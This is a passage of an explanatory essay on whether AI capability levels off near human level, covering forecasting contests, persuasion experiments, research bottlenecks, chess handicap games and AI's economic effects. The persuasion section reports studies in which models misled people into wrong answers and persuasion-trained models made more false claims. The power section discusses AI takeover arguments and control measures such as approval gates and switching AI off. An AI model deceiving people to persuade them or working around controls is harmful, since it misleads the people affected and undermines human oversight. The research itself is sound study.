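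The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees with the pair about most things, but in July 2026 he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had never found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He called it a great test case. If AI levels off once it matches the best forecasters, there may be something special about the human level, and the pair may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI far surpasses the best forecasters, it may do the same in other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

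The test is unusually clear because Narayanan and Kapoor named the tasks in advance, when AI was still well behind, and because forecasts are scored against what actually happens, whereas the TASTE comparison of research proposals relied on experts' opinions. A model also can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't happened. Forecasting uses a much wider mix of abilities than chess does.

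### How chance hides differences in skill

Irreducible error is the error that remains even for a perfect predictor, because the outcome is partly random. Suppose a candidate has a true chance of 70% of winning an election. One common way to score a forecast is to count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the forecast and square the result. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70%, and scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if he loses. Her expected score is

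0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, then

expected squared error = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster. Somebody who knows nothing about the election and says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, which is only 0.04 worse than the best possible forecaster's, so a large improvement in skill can change the score very little.

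Luck can easily outweigh such small differences. Over fifty independent questions like this one, the forecaster who says 60% will beat the perfect forecaster about 22% of the time. The expected gap between them would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, only after about 340 questions.

The "true chance" also depends on what a forecaster could have found out. An election result may look 70% likely to someone who reads the English-language press and 95% likely to someone who has read the early local results. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes for example how its AI read Amharic election results in the electoral board's documents to answer a question about Ethiopia (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, Telling the Future, 2026). Some error that looks irreducible to a person with a few hours to spare may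 therefore come from documents they didn't read.

People also differ a lot in how far ahead they can forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues on "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So most forecasters were well below the limit of what can be predicted, but the study doesn't show whether the superforecasters had reached it.

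### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the most careful contest between AI and people. Its AI entrants, called bots, are usually programs that search for news, prompt a language model for several forecasts and combine them.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares ten professional forecasters with ten bots that answered the same 99 questions in spring 2026. Typical questions in the tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or what petrol would cost in the United States in April. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get into the team by being lucky on these 99.

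Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to what actually happened:

bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well. If the bots gave the actual outcome 70% and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots scored about −13 on that question. The last column of the table converts each average score back into a ratio of probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the latest season.

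| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome, as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 99% |
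| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 99.7% |

The summer interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 93.5% of the time. Either the professionals or the bots may still be slightly better, but we can't tell which from the data.

For the first four seasons, the bots showed no clear improvement against the professionals, but they then closed nearly the whole gap in less than a year. Within months of mid-2025, it was clear that AI had not levelled off well below the best people, although the scores up to then could reasonably have suggested that it had.

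The best individual professionals are still ahead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bots seem to have different strengths from the professionals. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, but the difference matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about geopolitical events. A contest that mixes elections with petrol prices and aircraft deliveries could end in a draw even if people were still better at forecasting elections.

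### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots, and each season has about fifty questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, as Hindustan Times reported.

In July, Metaculus's own forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer's Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus (2026) lists the fall Cup as running from 28 August to 1 January, so this was the same contest. But events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so the bot's win is only weak evidence that the forecasters had underrated the bots.

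Whoever comes first has probably been lucky as well as skilled. If fifty questions often fail to separate a perfect forecaster from a mediocre one, they can't reliably rank hundreds of entrants. The rankings also change a lot from season to season. When Alexander looked at the summer Cup partway through, only two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's strongest bots had dropped to 40th.

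Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He may have been lucky, excellent forecasting may have become cheap enough for a hobbyist, or both. His bot was also leading a separate contest for AIs only.

The Cup is a weaker test of the prediction than the team contest for other reasons too. The people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world, and they compete as individuals. Points go to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which rewards entrants who update their forecasts often. A bot can do that at any hour without getting bored. Narayanan and Kapoor might treat people's difficulty in keeping up as one of the minor human weaknesses they were unsure how to count. De Neufville, whose company's bot came third in the spring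 Cup, compares such results to exhibition matches.

### Are the bots copying people?

On ForecastBench, a separate project, several AI systems were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

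Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams, which randomised experiments have shown to be more accurate. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound, and Narayanan and Kapoor had teams in mind. The company also cited Metaculus's professionals, who had led the bots by a large margin in earlier seasons. That argument is now out of date, because in the 2026 seasons a team of professionals who could discuss every question at best drew with the bots.

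Good Judgment's other objection is harder to dismiss. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices for questions, its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, so it was almost entirely repeating them. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. In a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

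If bots mostly copy markets, their accuracy would level off near that of the best human forecasters even if the world were much more predictable than the markets imply. The plateau would come from the method, so we couldn't use it to judge how much error is irreducible. Similarly, the old calculation about weather records set a limit on only one way of forecasting.

Some bots have made money by betting against markets, which they couldn't have done just by copying market prices. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such stories are selected from a large number of traders, most of whom have no comparable gains to report. Alexander adds that a bot can search hundreds of small markets for bad prices while a person is still studying one, so profits may come from speed and thoroughness as much as from better judgement. The developer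 told him that he couldn't repeat his gains because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

### Why a draw doesn't settle the question

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows AI to catch up with trained people, and fails only if AI then goes well past them. Their critics also expect AI to reach the human level on its way up, so both sides could have predicted the results of 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the pair, describes their claims about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, but it is too early to call the forecasting claim falsified.

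The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but only one point between spring and summer. Either a ceiling or chance could explain this pattern, because a one-point change is far too small to be statistically significant and two seasons are too few to show a plateau.

The score might also stay near zero while the bots continue to improve, because it measures them against people who use AI themselves. De Neufville says top forecasters already rely on it to find information and check their analysis. A forecaster at another startup, Mantic, treats the company's AI like a colleague. If better bots help the professionals forecast better, both teams could become more accurate every year and still score about the same. To find out whether unaided people are near the limit, Metaculus would need a second team of professionals who agreed not to use AI, though it might have trouble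 checking that they complied.

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how large a lead would count as meaningful. Suppose the bots were truly three points better, meaning they gave about 3% more probability to what happened. That lead would reach twice its standard error after about 150 shared questions if scores varied as little as in spring, or about 450 if they varied as much as in summer. At spring's rate of 99 questions a season, that would take two to five seasons. A ten-point lead would show up much sooner.

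A single AI win would be weak evidence against the pair's prediction. On Metaculus' *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?*, forecasters give a 98% chance that AI will beat a team of professionals at least once before 2030. If a narrow win is enough, an AI that was only as good as the professionals would have about the same chance. With nine more contests, each a coin toss, it would have a 99.8% chance of winning at least one.

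There are good reasons to expect the bots to become better forecasters than the best people. Developers can give a bot only the information that existed on some past date, have it forecast what happened next, then change its instructions and try again. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know. Some of the bots' faults are also simple, such as failing to open web pages that people can read easily, so fixing them should help. De Neufville has a stake in the industry, but a year earlier he doubted that language models could compete with the best people, and he has since changed his mind.

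Forecasts about AI give another reason to doubt that the best forecasters are near the limit. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems before the end of the year. These are famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Even good forecasters should be wrong about 5% of the things they call 95% certain, and these misses may all reflect one mistake, because progress in different areas of AI tends to happen together. But Alexander also says that AI specialists have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. If so, part of the superforecasters' error was avoidable.

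AI may still have a lot of room to improve on other kinds of question. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election, the AIs of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. About a year later, experts there told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts. Forecasts over several years are harder to test, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough. So AI could level off near the best people on one kind of question while it is still behind on another and ahead on a third.

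AI has made forecasts much cheaper, even if their accuracy improves no further. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to answer a question. Alexander asked the startup FutureSearch's AI whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The AI took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%.

### Persuasion

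Narayanan and Kapoor limit their other prediction to persuading people to act against their own interests, because a person loses nothing by changing a stated opinion. They criticise an earlier evaluation of AI models for this reason. Some of its tests only asked participants whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. Others involved a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which plenty of people would do without any manipulation. Such tests provide little evidence of whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous, as the evaluators acknowledged.

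Most experiments that compare AI with human persuaders measure opinions. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as they were. The study compared GPT-4 with ordinary participants, not trained persuaders, so we can conclude only that it was at or above the level of a typical person.

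Kobi Hackenburg, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) used a higher standard in *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Role-Playing Large Language Models and Human Experts on Polarized U.S. Political Issues*. They tested written messages from GPT-4 against messages from professional persuasion experts on almost 5,000 people. GPT-4 roughly matched the experts overall and beat them on some issues. So, at least for short political messages, it was already at expert level two years before Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction. But a short message leaves little room for skill, and even the best writer may not change many people's views on immigration in a couple of paragraphs.

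Research on model size supports this. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested messages from 24 models on about 26,000 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones, and most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on the subject.

Conversations leave more room for improvement, because the persuader can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by a team that again included Hackenburg, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models moved opinions by about 1.6 percentage points more for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points, which could swing a close election but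 is far from controlling what people think. Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect, making it as much as 51% more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, but those claims were false more often than other models' claims. Neither study found a limit at the human level, though both suggest that size alone is a slow way to make a model more persuasive.

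*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into particular answers, some of which were wrong. Some persuaders were people who could earn a bonus for succeeding, and the rest were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Participants chose the answer their persuader argued for about 8 percentage points more often when the persuader was Claude. Claude was better than the human persuaders at leading people to both right and wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less as a result.

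These people did act against their own interests, but only because they believed the answer was right. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that deceiving someone about a fact is different from persuading him to do what he knows will hurt him, but that distinction would exclude most fraud, since scam victims usually expect to gain. Their better reply is that the stakes were small and the human persuaders, though paid, were not trained. A quiz taker loses only part of a bonus if she is fooled, so she has little reason to be suspicious. Someone asked by a stranger to empty her savings account has far more reason to check the story with her bank or family, and a professional con artist may spend months preparing to ask.

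## Does more intelligence bring more power?

Even if AI surpasses people at forecasting, persuasion and everything else that takes thought, it might gain little power, because people owe much of their own power to things other than intelligence. Generals and prime ministers are rarely the cleverest people in their countries. Much of what people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines, also depends on physical work and experiments that take time however clever the person in charge is.

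### Individual and accumulated intelligence

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas, along with furniture and electronics. Bob's advantage comes from living among people who have shared and accumulated discoveries for thousands of years, and who can coordinate through banks and the internet. Grace concludes that this accumulated intelligence explains far more of human power than individual intelligence does.

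Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think it comes mainly from technology. Modern people differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and deny that AI is more intelligent than such people in any useful sense.

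On this view, as Grace puts it, a person twice as clever as anyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as good. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a comfortable advantage but gives them no control over anybody. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might have none of them. If it can't own property or earn a wage, the profits from its work will go to its owners.

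Like the Swedish data on chief executives, the income figures compare people with one another, not with AI. The comparison with Alice also fits AI imperfectly, because an AI that has read much of the internet starts with a large part of Bob's inheritance, though not all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge, which an AI would have to learn on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation.

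### Factories and drug trials

In 1943 the United States began gathering some of the best physicists alive at Los Alamos to design an atomic bomb. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, treats this as an early trial of the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to become. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced uranium and plutonium took 80%. If machines had done all the work at Los Alamos instantly and for free, the project would still have cost 96% as much.

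But the share of the cost spent on thinking doesn't measure how much the thinking mattered. Without the work that the 4% paid for, the plants would have produced metal that nobody knew how to turn into a bomb. Ignorance also made the plants more expensive. The project pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once because nobody could tell which would work, and it gave up on gas centrifuges, which later did the same job with a small fraction of the electricity. A cleverer team might have got centrifuges working sooner and needed a much smaller plant, but it would still have had to build one.

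Intelligence can save less time in drug trials. In September 2026 the company Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the large trial that usually comes before approval. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. However quickly an AI designs such a drug, doctors have to wait to see whether patients' lungs scar more slowly. Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, writes in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that making a molecule typically takes days to weeks, and testing whether it is toxic typically takes weeks to months.

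Developers of self-driving cars faced the same obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the cars with AlphaZero, since both improved by repeatedly practising and learning from the results. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so developers had to proceed carefully.

AI could still make drug development much more productive without making any trial shorter. Suppose one drug in ten succeeds in trials. If AI helped a company choose candidates well enough that half succeeded, the company would need two sets of trials for each approved drug instead of ten. The same budget would then produce five times as many medicines.

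### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Imagine a research project that takes 100 months, of which people spend 40 thinking and 60 running experiments. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast and needs only 1/*m* of the experiments, then

months needed = 40/*s* + 60/*m*

An AI that thought instantly would remove the 40 months of thinking, so the project would take 60 months instead of 100, making it about 1.7 times as fast. No increase in the speed of thought could make it faster than that. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

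| Thinking | Experiments | Months needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | All of them | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10 times as fast | All of them | 64 | 1.6 |
| Instant | All of them | 60 | 1.7 |
| As before | Half of them | 70 | 1.4 |
| Instant | Half of them | 30 | 3.3 |
| Instant | A tenth of them | 6 | 16.7 |

Fast thinking and well-chosen experiments help more together than separately. Halving the number of experiments saves 30 months however fast the thinking is, but when thinking takes no time, those 30 months are half of the total. So a bottleneck strictly limits what faster thinking can achieve, but limits good judgement much less. The online essay *You can't skip exploration* similarly argues that no reasoner can skip experiments, but a better one may choose them better.

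### How well does AI choose experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill with eight problems in AI research, such as training language models and choosing the data for them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 AI models and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. The model or expert described each experiment in words. A separate AI, the same one for everybody, then wrote the code, ran it and reported the result, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours.

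The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best expert on each problem. Where the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score, the model would typically have needed about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the ratio varied widely between problems. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. If the 2.3 ratio held in the 100-month project, the experiments would take 26 months, and with instant thinking the project would go 3.8 times as fast.

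TasteVal's results might well not hold for other research. Its experiments run on a single chip, and a program can usually score the result in under ten minutes, so a researcher gets many chances to learn from mistakes. Most research lacks a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The comparison is unfair to the model because the experts knew the rule, and four problems are too few to establish that the drop was real. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read closely, models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky result.

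The models succeeded by using known methods. Every component in 540 of their submissions was already in the research literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so the test can't show that people are more original than the models.

A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 past experiments, along with the results that had come before each one, and asked them to predict each score. The models had already closed half the gap between a naive guess and the irreducible error, which comes from random variation between repeats of the same experiment. On the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Extra thinking may also help. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it often wrote down its predictions in advance and decided what would make it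 abandon an experiment. It became 1.38 times as efficient, though the confidence interval includes no improvement.

### A simulation in which every test takes the same time

Luuk thinks choosing experiments well has its own limit, and he built a simulation to find it. An agent starts with some knowledge and tests hypotheses one at a time. Some hypotheses are useful and the rest are dead ends. The agent can't test certain hypotheses until it has confirmed others. Similarly, Archimedes couldn't have arrived at relativity without the mathematics and measurements of later centuries, however brilliant he was.

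Luuk represents intelligence by a number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the most useful hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, then

chance that a test succeeds = β + (1 − β)*r*

An ordinary agent in the simulation has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has 0.9. When 5% of the hypotheses are useful, their chances of success are 14.5% and 90.5%, so the superintelligent agent makes progress about 6.2 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises towards a limit of 9 (0.9/0.1). A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital world and 100 in the physical world.

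| Setting | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, few dead ends | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approval gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approval gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Approval gates are points where the agent has to wait for permission. In the digital setting, they made the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long. The ordinary agent took only 1.6 times as long, because it was already wasting most of its time without them. Luuk infers that governments should worry less about how intelligent an AI is than about what it can access.

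But an agent that finishes in a ninth of the time has a large advantage. If each physical test took a month, the superintelligent agent would finish in about ten months and the ordinary one in more than seven years. The ceiling of 9 also depends entirely on the values Luuk chose for β, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. If it were 0.01 for them, the ceiling would be 90.

Luuk's assumption that every test takes a fixed time is harder to defend. He calls it the model's strongest commitment, and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster. He replies that researchers would have to test the new instrument too, which is true, but they would only have to do it once. Suppose it takes ten months to check a new method that cuts each test from a month to a day. With ten tests left, the method saves no time. With 100 left, the researchers finish in a little over 13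 months instead of 100. The assumption is therefore reasonable for short projects but misleading for long ones.

The race to build an aeroplane shows how a change of method can help. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his machine plunged into the Potomac River. The Wrights tried as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, where each test was cheap. Mukunda tells the story to show that inventors need constant correction from the real world. He is right, but the Wrights also found a much quicker way to get that correction, and they beat a better-funded rival.

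AI has begun to take part in this kind of work. *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (Buntz, 2026) describes how GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to make a certain protein more cheaply. The robots tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, and the cost fell by 40%. Testing one mixture a month would have taken 3,000 years. However, GPT-5 learned from the results in only six rounds, or about one a month. A project in which each step depended on the one before would have advanced only six steps in that time, however many robots it had.

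The result wasn't due to GPT-5 alone, either. People chose the problem and set the limits of the search. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the largest improvement came when the scientists gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools, but that they switched to better biological ingredients at the same time.

### Chess without a rook

An agent's power also depends on the resources it starts with. Chess lets us measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because a strong program can start a game with some of its pieces missing. Several people outside the main project have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, for such games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run them, values a missing knight at about 3 pawns, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8.

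In fast chess, Leela can overcome a very large handicap. It beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, 14–2 when playing without a knight and 9.5–4.5 without a rook, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. It also drew a match against him without its queen, at an even faster speed.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest in which Leela started each game without its queen and its opponent started without only a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Several grandmasters failed, even after he allowed them an extra second for each move. Jeffery Xiong, among the world's strongest players of fast chess, finally won 20–14 after losing more games than he won on his first day.

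Leela does much worse when people have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, starting without a rook, performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games against top grandmasters, but like one rated 2,321 in slow games, where each human player had 90 minutes. Its opponents in the slow games were much weaker, and Leela tends to perform worse against weaker players, so extra time may not explain the whole difference. Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would be an even match for a player rated about 2,400 when starting without a rook, and about 2,600 when starting without a knight. The best human players are rated well above both. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat Leela in a slow match in which it started without a knight.

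Leela wins by keeping the position so complicated that its opponent eventually makes a mistake. It loses to people who calmly simplify the game while they are ahead. This takes great care, and everyone who beat it in Jerusalem scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy.

Grace doubts that an advantage in intelligence will always outweigh an advantage in other resources. Chess supports this doubt, since even a superhuman player loses if its handicap is large enough, though the handicap has to be surprisingly large when the opponent is playing in a hurry. Outside chess, an AI that started with few resources could try to earn money or win allies. Its opponents would also have more options, such as changing the rules, switching it off or getting help from another AI.

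That last option would have ruined Kaufman's contest, so he denied the prize to anyone suspected of using a chess program. A player with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would almost certainly beat Leela. This seems to be the kind of comparison Narayanan and Kapoor favour. But they concede that at chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice. Such a person would be powerful only as long as the program was trying to win for them.

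### Ways round a bottleneck

People who expect intelligence to bring great power can accept nearly everything Grace says about history. If humans came to dominate chimpanzees and other animals by accumulating knowledge, machines that accumulated knowledge faster should gain power faster. People accumulate knowledge slowly. A scientist spends 20 years or more learning before she discovers anything, reads only a tiny part of what her colleagues write, and takes much of her skill with her when she retires. Grace herself guesses that AI will be better than people at using humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. She uses her argument mainly to doubt that a few machines somewhat cleverer than people could quickly take over the world.

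Luuk replies that knowledge achieves little without control, by which he means the set of actions that an agent has the access and permission to carry out. He writes an agent's effect on the world as

effect = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge and *C* is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent has no control, its effect is zero, no matter how clever it is. Suppose that *K* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.1. Raising intelligence from 0.1 to 1 raises the effect only from 0.155 to 0.2. Doubling control instead doubles the effect, to 0.31.

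These results follow from the shape of the formula, which Luuk doesn't offer as a calibrated law. The formula also treats control as a separate input, although clever people often gain power by getting more control. The epidemiologist who found the source of the cholera had no authority over the well, but she could persuade the mayor to close it. Luuk answers that good institutions can block this route, for example by requiring several people to approve any dangerous action. He accepts that this protection is weakest in purely digital systems, where an agent can fail and try again within seconds.

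In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asked how much progress each increment of intelligence brings, which he called the "marginal returns to intelligence", and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. His answer depends on the field. As The Korea Times reports, he noted that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them, so a superintelligence might not help them much. But he also predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

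That would be a tenfold speed-up. To finish the 100-month project in ten months, an AI that thought instantly would have to need only a sixth as many experiments. TasteVal's ratio is 2.3, not six, but Jaffe and Sherburn found that it had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would pass six in a little over four months. The quality of the models' final results doubled only about every 15 months. Nobody has shown that either trend applies to biology.

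Some critics think Amodei is too cautious, because nobody knows how much a superintelligence could learn from existing data or how many new experiments it would need. They add that people's abilities differ greatly even though all human brains run on about 20 watts, which suggests to them that returns to intelligence don't fall sharply just above the human level. One critic also argues that the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard, so in principle a reasoner could calculate many results instead of testing for them. But nobody could work out a dog's anatomy from the laws of physics without some information about dogs, and simulating a whole animal atom by atom would be impractical.

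The history of science has examples that support each side. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the recorded motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune on the first night they looked. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964, but as Luuk notes, nobody detected it until 2012. The astronomers already had a good enough telescope, but the physicists had to wait for a new accelerator. A superintelligence might quickly make many discoveries like that of Neptune. For discoveries like that of the Higgs boson, it would have to get the equipment built, and its advantage would depend on whether it could design something cheaper.

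### Why had daily life changed so little by 2026?

By July 2026 AI was solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades, yet the economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, observed that most people still drove to work, sat in front of a computer and collected a paycheck. Employment had barely changed, and productivity growth was decent but unspectacular. Smith believed that machines smarter than people already existed, so he wanted to know why they had made so little difference.

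The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks, such as governance. François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because a nearly perfect sphere can't get much rounder. Machines will still have faster processing and better memory, but Chollet thinks people can mostly get these from tools. Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but produces no new facts. Smith had suggested something similar. He thinks Terence Tao sounds superhuman when talking about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person if asked where to have lunch.

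Bottlenecks and diminishing returns should have different effects. If bottlenecks limit AI's impact, AI should change work most where there are fewest of them, and its effects should keep growing for years as people learn to use it. Electricity followed this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and clear gains in productivity, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories to benefit. If diminishing returns limit AI's impact, better models should soon stop making much difference even where there are no bottlenecks.

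The evidence so far better fits the view that bottlenecks limit what intelligence can do. Programming has few bottlenecks, because programmers get quick feedback and rarely need a regulator's permission, and Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge, according to The Korea Times. Elsewhere, many people used AI, but only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of all working hours.

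Research gets harder over time. Mukunda cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But this measures how much adding researchers helps after others have made the easier discoveries, not how much a cleverer researcher would achieve.

The small effects of AI by mid-2026 are weak evidence about superintelligence. The models at that time were not superintelligent by Good's definition or Bostrom's, since people still outperformed them at some intellectual tasks, such as judging research proposals. They had also been solving famous problems for only a few months, too short a time to run a drug trial or rebuild a factory. Smith himself expects that AI could bring huge gains in productivity even if it never becomes much cleverer than people, because companies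 can build more of it whenever they like.

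## What could many copies of an AI of ordinary human ability do?

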